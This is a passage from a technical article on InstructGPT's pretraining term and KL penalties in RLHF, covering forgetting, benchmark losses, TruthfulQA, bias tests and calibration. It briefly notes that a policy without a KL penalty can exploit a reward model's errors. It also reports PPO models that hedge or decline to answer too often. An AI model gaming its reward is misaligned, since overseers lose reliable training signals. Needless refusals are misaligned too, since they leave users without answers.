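But the relation may not hold once old text is added to the training. In the table above, the two runs with β at 0.02 end with the same KL divergence on the rewarded task, but they score almost 0% and 88% on the old task. It is also unclear whether the penalty explains why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to training on the model's own outputs.

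Phan and colleagues more recently tested what a KL penalty adds when a developer already uses replay. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on reasoning problems whose answers a program could check. Training on reasoning alone lowered its score on LISA, a test of picking out regions of an image, from 65.1 to 57.6. Mixing in general data in equal shares kept the score at 65.2.

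Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to that mixture left LISA at 65.1 and lowered the scores on eight of the nine benchmarks, though some of the differences were small. On MMMU-Pro, a reasoning benchmark, the score fell from 31.9 to 29.6. Only the score on OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, rose, from 38.1 to 39.6. Phan and colleagues did not test the KL penalty without replay, so their results cannot show how much it would have preserved on its own. The results do suggest that the penalty added little protection beyond what the general data already provided, and that it interfered with learning.

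The KL penalty is still useful alongside the pretraining term. Ouyang and colleagues also varied β with the pretraining term in place and asked people to rate the answers. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The two-weight model illustrates a possible reason why some penalty is needed. When β is zero, nothing limits a, so training can raise it indefinitely without affecting the old task. That is harmless if the reward is correct, but it lets the policy exploit a real reward model's errors. OpenAI therefore kept a small KL penalty to control the policy's behavior on customers' prompts and used the pretraining term to preserve abilities elsewhere.

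### A KL penalty on old text

InstructGPT's experiment changed the weight and the reference model but always applied the penalty to customers' prompts. Developers can also compute a KL penalty on old text, and the results then look very different. In one experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. They compared two ways of using old text during the fine-tuning:

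- a next-token loss, as in InstructGPT's pretraining term
- a forward KL penalty, which compares the model's predictions for each next token with those of the frozen starting model

The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, with the next-token loss only slightly behind, both on real pretraining text and on text the model had generated. On self-generated text, the two losses have the same gradient on average, so Marek and colleagues attribute the gap to noise. The next-token loss uses only the single token that comes next, while the KL penalty uses the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary.

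The gap was much larger when Marek and colleagues did not have the original pretraining text. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so they substituted text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. They measured forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty on this substitute text almost eliminated forgetting, but the next-token loss caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that the next-token loss makes the model learn an unfamiliar distribution, whereas the KL penalty only penalizes changes to its predictions.

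These experiments indicate that the usual penalty fails because of the text developers compute it on. They were supervised, so they do not establish that a KL penalty on old text would beat InstructGPT's version of the term inside PPO. A developer who moved the penalty onto old text would still need a supply of that text and extra computation to process it, but would not need another model in memory, because PPO already keeps a frozen reference model.

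### Forgetting in a two-mode mixture

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove when the two directions of KL lead to forgetting in a much simplified setting. A model's outputs fall into two clusters, or modes: the old behaviour, with distribution $p_o$, and the new behaviour, with distribution $p_n$. Both are Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread and different centres. There are no prompts. The desired result of training is a mixture in which the old behaviour has a share α, and the model is a mixture in which it has a share w:

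$$p_\alpha = \alpha\, p_o + (1-\alpha)\, p_n \qquad\qquad q_w = w\, p_o + (1-w)\, p_n$$

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In mass forgetting, the best value of w for the training objective is zero, so the model stops producing the old behaviour. In the other kind, the model still produces the old behaviour, but the centre of the old mode drifts from its correct position.

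Their theorem on the forward KL concerns SFT on new data alone, which minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,q_w)$. This loss rises with w because any probability the model gives to old outputs could have gone to the outputs in the data. Its only minimum is therefore at w = 0, where the model has lost the old behaviour even though it began with a perfect copy. If the modes do not overlap, the loss is −log(1 − w), which is 0.69 at w = 0.5 and 0.11 at w = 0.1.

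Overlap between the modes weakens this effect only slightly. The gradient on the logit of w equals w minus a leakage term, which is the average probability that the model would attribute a new output to the old mode. For Gaussian modes whose centres are a distance δ apart, in units of their spread, the leakage is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{w}{1-w}}\; e^{-\delta^2/8}$$

When w is 0.5 and δ is 4, the leakage is at most 0.07, so the gradient is at least 0.43 and training lowers w. Apart from this bound, the result holds for any two distinct distributions, not just Gaussians.

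The theorems on the reverse KL are more encouraging. If training minimises the divergence from the model to $p_\alpha$, the loss has its minimum, zero, at w = α with the new mode in the right place, so the old behaviour keeps its intended share. If the old mode starts in the right place, the gradient that could move it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$ as the separation δ between the modes grows. Training that starts close enough to the optimum also converges to it exponentially fast.

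This could be read as a defence of the KL penalty, because RLHF with such a penalty also minimises a reverse KL. Maximising the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the model to

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The two-weight model follows this rule. At β = 2, the factor for a reward of 1 is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, which turns even odds into 62% against 38%.

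The theorems, however, assume a target that already contains the old behaviour in the right proportion. In RLHF, that proportion depends on the rewards and on β. Suppose the reference model gives the old behaviour a 90% share, and the new behaviour receives a reward one point higher. The old behaviour's share of the target is 85% at β = 2, 55% at β = 0.5, and less than one part in 10²⁰ at β = 0.02. At β = 0.02, minimising the reverse KL would move the model accurately towards a target that almost never produces the old behaviour.

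Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a related result for TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model while it searches for a solution to a single hard problem. Its objective gives extra weight to high-reward outputs and includes a KL penalty. When the modes overlap and the new mode earns more reward, the best w is zero unless the penalty's weight exceeds a threshold.

A larger obstacle to applying the theorems to RLHF is that their setting has no prompts. In the mixture, a model that still has some of the old behaviour will eventually produce it, and training can then respond to it. A language model that receives only requests for slogans and stories will rarely produce a translation from French, even if it can translate well. The guarantee for the reverse KL therefore does not cover abilities that only other prompts would bring out.

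The analysis of replay explains why old examples have to enter the training data. If they make up a share λ of the data, the best value of w, the model's learned share of old behaviour, is exactly λ, so 10% old data leads to 10% old behaviour. If the data stays the same and a fixed share of old outputs is mixed into the model's own distribution instead, training still drives w to zero, and the only old behaviour left is the share added by hand. The forward KL averages over the data, so only a change to the data can move its minimum. InstructGPT's pretraining term meets this condition because training raises the likelihood of actual pretraining passages.

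Replay helps the reverse KL in a different way, by making batches less likely to miss the old behaviour by chance. It leaves the minimum unchanged. If the old behaviour has a 1% share, 53% of batches of 64 outputs will contain no example of it, and the model will update as though only the new behaviour existed. When old examples replace a fraction λ = 5% of the samples, only 2% of batches contain none. Reweighting the samples can then keep the average gradient the same, with no weight above 1/(1 − λ), or about 1.05.

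PPO-ptx combines a penalised reward on customers' prompts with a forward KL on pretraining text, and the theorems do not cover that sum. The rule that the model retains old behaviour in proportion to its share of the data also applies only loosely to language models. In the mixture, the probabilities of the two behaviours sum to one, so raising one lowers the other. In a language model, the prompt usually indicates which behaviour is needed, so a model with enough spare capacity can keep all of its French while it learns to write better slogans.

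## What the term preserved on standard benchmarks

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much French and several other skills GPT-3 models kept after training on human preferences. They ran the same public benchmarks on GPT-3, their SFT models, models trained with PPO alone, and models trained with PPO-ptx, which adds the pretraining term, at all three sizes. With solved examples in the prompt, the pretraining term recovered at least 74% of the performance the largest model had lost under PPO on each of the four tasks where they reported an alignment tax. Without solved examples it recovered less, and on the two reading tests it did not help the smaller models.

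### What the four benchmarks ask

- **SQuADv2** gives the model a background paragraph and a question about it. If the paragraph does not contain the answer, the model should reply "Not in background". OpenAI used 11,873 questions.
- **DROP** also asks about a passage, but the answer often takes some counting or comparison. One passage lists the percentage of a city's population in each age group, and the question is which group had the second most people. The target answer is "25 to 44". There are 9,536 questions.
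- **French to English** consists of 1,500 sentences from the 2015 WMT translation contest, with BLEU as the score.
- **HellaSwag** describes a scene, such as people water-skiing, and offers four continuations. There are 10,042 questions, and guessing would get a quarter of them right.

The models wrote answers to the first three. OpenAI always took the most probable next token and cut the answer at the first line break. For SQuADv2 and DROP, it then computed F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that are in the target with the share of the target's words that are in the answer. A perfect match scores 100. On HellaSwag, OpenAI instead counted the given continuation with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice.

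A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the real question. For SQuADv2 and DROP, these are four other passages with their questions, and for the other two tasks, they are 15 examples. A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples.

### The largest model with solved examples

These are the few-shot scores of the 175B models. The last column is the gain from PPO to PPO-ptx divided by the drop from GPT-3 to PPO.

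| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 | 191% |

PPO alone lowered GPT-3's score by a quarter on SQuADv2 and by a third on translation. These losses are large, even considering that OpenAI's prompts were almost all in English and included few reading questions. Adding the pretraining term reversed most of them, but PPO-ptx still scored 3.2 BLEU points below GPT-3 on translation and 1.9 points below it on DROP. Ouyang and colleagues also list SQuADv2 among the tasks where PPO-ptx lagged behind GPT-3. It did lag with zero-shot prompts at every size and with few-shot prompts at 1.3B, but not with few-shot prompts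 at 175B, the setting for the SQuADv2 loss given above.

HellaSwag is the only one of the four benchmarks on which PPO-ptx clearly beat GPT-3. It is also the closest to the pretraining objective, because the score depends entirely on which text the model assigns the highest probability. Some of the gain may come from the extra pretraining text PPO-ptx was trained on, up to 4.2 billion tokens more than GPT-3. The comparison includes no GPT-3 model trained on the same extra text, so it cannot separate the effect of preserving the skill from the effect of training it further.

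PPO lowered scores on some benchmarks but not others. On QuAC, where the questions about a passage form a conversation, the few-shot score fell from 45.38 for GPT-3 to 36.00 for PPO, but was 46.99 with the pretraining term (PPO-ptx). The Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks which noun a pronoun refers to, has only 104 questions. GPT-3 got 83 right, PPO 68 and PPO-ptx 82. On RTE, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage, PPO raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.1%, and PPO-ptx reached 76.5%. On SST, which asks whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative, all three models scored about 94%.

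PPO lowered the policy's scores on DROP and QuAC, even though OpenAI had built the reward model from a 6B GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public datasets that included both. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored only answers to customers' prompts, so whatever it had learned about DROP passages had little chance to affect the policy.

HellaSwag has around 10,000 questions, so its sampling error is under half a percentage point, much less than the six-point gap between PPO and PPO-ptx. But OpenAI lists only one score per method and size, so the scores don't show how much results would vary between training runs with different random seeds.

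### The same models without solved examples

The results look weaker with zero-shot prompts, which are closer to how most people ask an assistant questions. The table gives the share of PPO's drop in score that the term recovered, calculated as before. A negative figure means that PPO-ptx scored below PPO.

| Benchmark | Prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 95% | 115% | 101% |
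| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 1% | −2% | 78% |
| DROP | few-shot | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| DROP | zero-shot | 0% | −22% | 15% |
| French to English | few-shot | 62% | 65% | 76% |
| French to English | zero-shot | 55% | 53% | 69% |

HellaSwag is not in the table because PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 at every size with both kinds of prompt.

On zero-shot DROP, the 175B GPT-3 scored 27.53, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23. The SFT model, trained without reinforcement learning, scored about as low, at 15.79. With four solved passages in the prompt, it scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3 in the same setting. Four examples are unlikely to teach a model to count, so the SFT model probably still had the ability but didn't use it with the zero-shot prompt.

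The form of the answers could explain much of this. If a model answers the question about age groups with "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", it is correct, but F1 gives it less than half marks because only three of its twelve words are in the target. Training on assistant-style answers may have taught the models to reply in full sentences, and the solved examples would then have shown them that a short phrase was enough. Mix-review, the earlier replay method, depended similarly on the style of the prompt.

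Format explains the SQuADv2 results less well. Even without the extra passages, OpenAI's template for that test includes an earlier question about the same paragraph and its answer, so the model has an example of a short answer. Yet the term barely changed the smaller models' scores, which went from 45.37 to 45.46 at 1.3B and from 47.42 to 47.23 at 6B, while the 175B score rose from 43.68 to 59.85. Three sizes are too few to establish that larger models benefit more, and Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

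The term's effect was most consistent on translation, where it recovered between half and three-quarters of the lost performance at every model size, with or without examples in the prompt.

The pretraining term sometimes reversed part of PPO's improvement over GPT-3. On RTE, the zero-shot accuracy of the 175B model was 56.3% for GPT-3, 70.4% for PPO and 66.8% for PPO-ptx, which adds the term. PPO-ptx answered ten fewer questions correctly than PPO. On SST, the scores were 89.8%, 92.0% and 90.0%. Pulling the model towards its old behaviour can undo gains as well as losses, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

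### Why the SFT scores are not the starting point

The SFT column is for the separate 16-epoch model, while reinforcement learning started from the two-epoch model with pretraining text mixed in, so the columns GPT-3, SFT, PPO and PPO-ptx are not successive stages of one model. At 175B, the few-shot SQuADv2 score is about 4 points lower for SFT than for GPT-3 and another 14 points lower for PPO, but the 14-point difference doesn't measure the effect of PPO alone.

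A longer run of PPO-ptx on the 1.3B model started out above GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2. The 1.3B SFT model scored below GPT-3 on both tests with either kind of prompt, and 12 points below on few-shot SQuADv2. The model that entered reinforcement learning had therefore kept these skills much better than the SFT model had. Fewer epochs and the mixed-in pretraining text could each have helped, but the published scores do not separate their effects.

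If the starting model was at least as good as GPT-3 on the reading tests, then the 1.3B PPO model's drop in scores on them happened during reinforcement learning, the stage the pretraining term acts on. OpenAI published no scores for the larger starting models, so the same conclusion is only likely for them.

### What the term cost in reward and ratings

To choose γ, OpenAI trained the 1.3B model with a range of values and measured its DROP and SQuADv2 scores and its reward on held-out prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that both benchmark scores recovered once γ reached about 20, and that some tasks were more sensitive to γ than others. The reward fell as γ rose. They settled on 27.8, which seemed to work at all three model sizes. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes the same tradeoff in Qwen's PPO training, where too large a coefficient impeded alignment and too small a coefficient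 barely reduced the alignment tax.

"Recovered" overstates the result for the 1.3B model. With γ at 27.8, its few-shot SQuADv2 score is within about half a point of GPT-3's, but it regained only 60% of the points it had lost on few-shot DROP, and none on either test zero-shot. The γ threshold of 20 also applies only to OpenAI's code and reward scale, for the same reasons that γ values don't transfer between codebases.

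Although the pretraining term lowered the reward, people on the whole did not like the answers less, so most of the gains from preference training evidently remained. OpenAI's contractors compared each model's answers with those of the 175B SFT model, using prompts from customers whose data had not gone into training, and also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Adding the pretraining term did not change their preferences much, and their ratings hardly depended on the exact value of γ. They preferred the 175B PPO-ptx model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions.

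The one exception was on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, where PPO-ptx did slightly worse than PPO alone at the larger sizes. This is surprising because such prompts are usually not phrased as instructions, so one might expect a model with more practice at continuing ordinary text to handle them better. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time, so these comparisons could easily miss a modest drop in preference. The paper's summary, that the term reduces the losses "without compromising labeler preference scores", is a little stronger than this evidence supports.

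### Longer training and learning rates

Ouyang and colleagues also trained the 1.3B model with the pretraining term for 512,000 episodes, twice the standard length, using three random seeds. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below them as training went on.

The term therefore did not bring the model to a stable balance on these tests. In the earlier two-weight model, the old task recovers as the reward gradient fades, but these runs ended with the old skills slightly worse than in GPT-3. One possible reason is noise in the pretraining gradient, since OpenAI had seen the loss on pretraining text rise when it used half as many passages per episode. Another is that the policy was still increasing its reward. Without a run of PPO alone at the same length, it is unclear how much the term slowed the decline.

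The choice of learning rate complicates the comparison between PPO and PPO-ptx, because PPO alone was more sensitive to it. For the 175B models, OpenAI had the resources to try only two rates, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶, and then picked the final models by human rating. The PPO and PPO-ptx models in the tables may therefore differ in learning rate as well as in γ. A difference in learning rate alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 18 points on SQuADv2, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps.

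### Tests by other groups

Models other than OpenAI's also lose benchmark performance during RLHF. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling as the reward rose, while common-sense scores first improved and then declined. Independent tests that compare training with and without the pretraining term are harder to find. The training toolkit *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) offers the term as an option called "Mixture Training", but cites InstructGPT for its benefit.

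Zheng and colleagues ran one such test on a 7B Chinese model. They used C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions from 52 disciplines at four levels of difficulty, with solved examples in the prompt. The model scored lower after PPO than after SFT, and PPO-ptx reduced the drop. This agrees with OpenAI's result, although the language, base model and reward model were different. The support is still thin because the researchers report only one benchmark and show its scores only in a bar chart. The run without the term used PPO-max, which the paper describes inconsistently, so the term may not have been fully off.

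Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, though it did not involve human preferences. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, then used reinforcement learning to teach it logic puzzles where it had to work out from clues who lives on which floor of a tower. A program checked the answers. Training raised the likelihood of correct answers, giving more weight to those for puzzles the model rarely solved. If 4 of 16 attempts at a puzzle were right, each of the four got a weight of 4 and the other twelve got zero. The training data in every run also included worked solutions to similar puzzles.

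Song and colleagues trained eight configurations with and without additional pretraining text, using two seeds for each. Four ran for 6,000 updates, and the other four ran for 12,000 and included some larger puzzles. The table gives the range over the four configurations in each group. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token on held-out pretraining text, and the benchmark score is the mean of five general tests.

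| Measure | Updates | Before RL | After RL, without the text | After RL, with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6,000 | 2.538–2.540 | 2.570–2.575 | 2.535–2.545 |
| Loss | 12,000 | 2.538–2.540 | 2.601–2.617 | 2.537–2.549 |
| Benchmark mean (%) | 6,000 | 41.85–42.00 | 41.65–42.01 | 41.85–42.13 |
| Benchmark mean (%) | 12,000 | 41.85–42.00 | 41.24–41.67 | 41.90–42.25 |

The loss was lower with pretraining text in all eight configurations and ended close to where it had been before reinforcement learning. This required little text, about a tenth as many tokens as the worked solutions, of which there were at most 32 for every 512 generated answers. If the answers and solutions were of similar length, pretraining text made up well under 1% of the tokens in each update, whereas in InstructGPT it probably made up most of them.

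The benchmark mean rose in seven of the eight configurations, always by less than 0.7 percentage points. There was little loss to recover, because reinforcement learning had lowered the mean by at most 0.6 points and a model this small scored near chance on some of the tests. The starting models scored about 28% on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, where chance is 25%. The result is consistent with InstructGPT's but is weak evidence of how much benchmark performance the term would preserve in a capable model.

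Adding pretraining text lowered performance on the puzzles in all but two of the comparisons, whether the researchers measured success on a single attempt or at least one success in 16 attempts. The decline was clearer than in InstructGPT, perhaps partly because a program graded the solutions. It accepted only completely correct ones, so its scores would show small declines that human raters might overlook.

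Song and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 0.76 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In some runs they mixed in up to 5% of text like that used in the last part of its earlier training, which included web pages, mathematics and code. Every mixture brought the loss on such text below its level before reinforcement learning, and scores on SciQ, a set of science questions, generally improved. Accuracy in mathematics fell very slightly. A strong KL penalty limited the rise in loss but reduced accuracy in mathematics much more. Coding accuracy was lower when they used more of this text, even though the text contained code and the model had become better at predicting it.

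## Whether the term protects factual accuracy

InstructGPT's results on common falsehoods are evidence against the claim that the pretraining term keeps a model accurate. On TruthfulQA, the models trained with the term gave fewer truthful answers than the models trained with PPO alone, at every size and with every prompt. OpenAI's headline figures on made-up content do not isolate the term's effect. The claim is plausible because language models get most of their facts from pretraining text, which the term rewards them for predicting. It is most plausible for closed-book recall, which OpenAI did not test.

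### Common falsehoods

TruthfulQA consists of 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues tried three prompts:

- The QA prompt puts six other questions and their answers before the real question.
- The instruction prompt tells the model to take the question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain.
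- The combined prompt gives the instruction and then the six examples.

They report the percentage of answers that were truthful and the percentage that were both truthful and informative. The answer "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative.

| Prompt | Size | Truthful: GPT-3 | Truthful: PPO | Truthful: PPO-ptx | Truthful and informative: GPT-3 | Truthful and informative: PPO | Truthful and informative: PPO-ptx |
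|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 1.3B | 31.2 | 54.6 | 29.7 | 19.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| QA | 6B | 22.0 | 58.6 | 47.6 | 18.6 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| QA | 175B | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Instruction | 1.3B | 34.0 | 63.4 | 35.5 | 21.2 | 55.9 | 33.9 |
| Instruction | 6B | 41.4 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 35.0 |
| Instruction | 175B | 57.0 | 87.9 | 81.5 | 22.6 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| Combined | 1.3B | 33.5 | 80.7 | 32.2 | 21.8 | 78.9 | 24.2 |
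| Combined | 6B | 34.8 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.7 | 70.4 | 39.9 |
| Combined | 175B | 43.8 | 94.4 | 61.0 | 24.2 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

PPO-ptx was less truthful than PPO in all nine comparisons, by 4 to 49 percentage points. At 1.3B, it scored within two points of GPT-3 with each prompt, so the term removed almost all of the gain from preference training. The 175B model kept about 90% of the gain with the QA prompt but only a third with the combined prompt.

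The nine rows come from three pairs of models answering the same questions, so they are not nine independent tests. The models in a pair may also differ in learning rate. The smallest gap is about 35 questions and could be partly chance, but most of the others are much too large for that.

PPO-ptx gave a smaller share of answers that were both truthful and informative than PPO in seven rows and a larger share in two, both with the instruction prompt. In those two rows, the PPO models often declined to answer. At 6B, 92.8% of the PPO model's answers were truthful but only 18.7% were also informative, so about 74% were true but uninformative. For PPO-ptx that share was 38%. PPO-ptx gave more useful answers than PPO, but its share of false answers was also higher, at 27% compared with 7%. If every false answer counts as an attempt, the PPO model was right in 72% of its attempts and the PPO-ptx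 model in 57%. At 175B the figures are 76% and 73%. In these two rows, the term made the models attempt more answers but did not make those attempts more accurate.

The scores come from an automatic method that the benchmark's creators introduced, in which versions of GPT-3 trained on human ratings judge each answer. According to a 2022 analysis by Evans, Lin and Hilton, this method overrates InstructGPT. OpenAI later thanked two of them in its paper for pointing out the problem. The scoring models had agreed with human judges about 90% of the time on other families of models. But InstructGPT often gives long answers with caveats such as "It is difficult to say definitively", and in the scoring models' training data, answers with caveats were more likely to be true. If PPO alone produces more such caveats than PPO-ptx, the automatic scores exaggerate the gap between them.

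Human ratings support part of the result. Raters found smaller gains over GPT-3, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "small but significant", with the exception of the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. So in the human ratings too, the smallest model lost its gain in truthfulness when OpenAI added the term. Ouyang and colleagues do not discuss how PPO and PPO-ptx compared in the human ratings of the larger models.

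The choice of questions could also put PPO-ptx at a disadvantage. The benchmark's creators filtered questions with GPT-3 and kept some because GPT-3 got them wrong. A model that the term keeps closer to GPT-3 would tend to share those errors. But when Ouyang and colleagues used only the questions not selected against GPT-3, the PPO models' lead over GPT-3 shrank by just a couple of points, so selection is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points or more at 1.3B.

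### How old text could restore old mistakes

The likeliest explanation, though OpenAI did not test it, is that the term restores GPT-3's misconceptions along with its skills. The term rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Suppose that a share f of the passages on coughing and heart attacks recommend it, and that the model gives the recommendation a probability of p. The average log-likelihood of that choice is

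$$L(p) = f\log p + (1-f)\log(1-p)$$

and its slope with respect to the logit of p is f − p. If f is 0.7 and preference training has lowered p to 0.1, the term pushes p up with a force of 0.6γ, and the push stops only when p is back at 0.7. For the sea that the Danube flows into, nearly all passages give the right answer, so the same push favours the truth. On this account, the term protects facts that most writers get right and works against corrections of facts that most writers get wrong. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions of the second sort.

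OpenAI's bias tests offer some indirect support. They use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, for example a sentence about a mechanic phoning a customer, once with "he" and once with "she". The researchers converted the probabilities of the two sentences into an entropy, which is 1 bit when the model finds them equally likely and falls as it favours one of them. A split of 79 to 21 gives 0.74 bits, and a split of 85 to 15 gives 0.61. These are the average entropies without any instruction in the prompt:

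| Test | Size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender (120 pairs) | 1.3B | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.760 |
| Winogender | 6B | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.719 |
| Winogender | 175B | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs (1,508 pairs) | 1.3B | 0.448 | 0.355 | 0.448 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 6B | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.434 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 175B | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

PPO lowered the entropy in every row, and PPO-ptx brought it back to within 0.01 bits of GPT-3's. OpenAI reads higher entropy as less bias, so by this measure PPO-ptx improved on PPO. Automatic toxicity scores also returned to GPT-3's level when the prompt had no instruction. The term therefore restored the model's earlier behaviour on ordinary sentences almost exactly.

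PPO-ptx's scores returned much less fully to GPT-3's when the prompt contained an instruction. When asked to be polite, respectful and unbiased, the 175B models scored 0.796 (GPT-3), 0.527 (PPO) and 0.696 (PPO-ptx) on Winogender. On CrowS-Pairs, PPO-ptx scored below PPO, at 0.243 against 0.270. This pattern makes sense if the term acts most strongly on text that resembles pretraining passages.

The TruthfulQA scores do not follow the same pattern. The gap at 175B was smallest with the QA prompt, which contains no instruction, and largest with the combined prompt. Adding the instruction to the six examples raised the PPO model's truthful score from 75.5 to 94.4 but lowered the PPO-ptx model's from 71.2 to 61.0. Ouyang and colleagues do not discuss this drop. Even if the pretraining term restored misconceptions, that alone would not explain why an instruction to avoid myths would make the model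 less truthful.

Hedging may partly explain why PPO-ptx scores lower than PPO on TruthfulQA. OpenAI had told its contractors to favour answers that admit uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that this taught the models to hedge too much. Because the pretraining term slightly reduces the reward a model reaches, PPO-ptx may have learned to hedge less than PPO did. That would lower its score even if its knowledge were no less accurate.

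Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI warn that mixing in pretraining data may make some undesirable behaviours more likely if the data contains them. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that announced the models, is more optimistic and says the term roughly maintains performance on safety and human preferences. That is fair for the preference ratings but hard to reconcile with the 1.3B model's scores on TruthfulQA, which OpenAI counted among its safety measures.

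### Calibration

A model that is often wrong does less harm if its confidence is low when it is likely to be mistaken. In a well-calibrated model, for instance, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct. The log-likelihood encourages something close to calibration because it is highest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, as in the formula above. A preference reward lacks this property, so if people always prefer the same answer, the reward keeps pushing that answer's probability towards one, and only the KL penalty limits the increase.

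The bias tests fit this account. Ouyang and colleagues found that models given an instruction were more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotypical. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on part of the MMLU exam and that later training worsened its calibration. OpenAI did not test whether a pretraining term would have prevented this.

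The term may improve calibration, but this remains a conjecture because InstructGPT's experiments did not compare confidence with correctness. The term closely restored GPT-3's entropies on ordinary sentences, which is a reason to expect a benefit. But entropy only measures how spread out the probabilities are, so a model can be suitably uncertain on average and still be confident about the wrong answers. Matching the frequencies in text also only helps if the text is mostly right.

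### Faithfulness to a supplied text

The fall in made-up content from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT measures the effect of the whole training process, not of the pretraining term alone, because GPT-3 had neither SFT nor reinforcement learning. This is the result people are most likely to cite as evidence for the term. Ouyang and colleagues chart PPO and PPO-ptx separately, but they pool the three model sizes, and their text gives no rate for PPO alone.

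The SFT model's hallucination rate makes it even harder to credit the term with the improvement. OpenAI's blog post lists rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The InstructGPT rate is lower than the 21% in the paper, but both figures are more than twice the SFT rate. Supervised training on people's example answers was apparently enough to produce the whole improvement, and the models trained with reinforcement learning that included the term made things up more often than the SFT model did.

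The term did not necessarily cause the increase. It could also come from the reward, the shorter supervised training of the starting model, or the length of the answers. The contractors marked each answer as containing made-up content or not, so a longer answer has more chances to be marked as containing some. If every sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an unsupported claim, about 10% of two-sentence answers and 23% of five-sentence answers will contain at least one.

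OpenAI's summarisation benchmark compares PPO with PPO-ptx. The models summarised 2,354 news articles, and each summary was scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its wording and word order it shares with a reference summary. The 175B models scored 0.196 (GPT-3), 0.227 (PPO) and 0.220 (PPO-ptx), so the term made little difference to the score. However, ROUGE-L is a poor measure of faithfulness, because a summary that changes "profit" to "loss" keeps nearly all of its overlap with the reference. The published scores for a second summarisation set, of Reddit posts, match the news scores to the third decimal for all twelve models. This suggests a copying error, so the Reddit scores can't be treated as further evidence.

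The term's large effect on reading comprehension when the prompt includes solved examples is better evidence that it can preserve the ability to use a supplied passage. But finding an answer in a passage and not adding to the passage are different skills, and a model can improve at only one of them.

### Closed-book recall and replay

The case for the term is strongest for ordinary facts, on which most text is right. The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments on continued pretraining, in which a model trained on one body of text is then trained on another. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, created 120,000 fictional people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 of these people, then on biographies of the other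 20,000. Because the people were fictional, the researchers knew exactly which facts each stage of training contained.

They tested recall by giving a model a person's name in a sentence worded in a new way and letting it complete the fact. After the first stage, the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160M produced the right first token for 95% of the facts and the complete fact for 81%. Training on the new people then erased most of this recall. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the old facts slowed the forgetting, but the model had still lost the old facts by the end.

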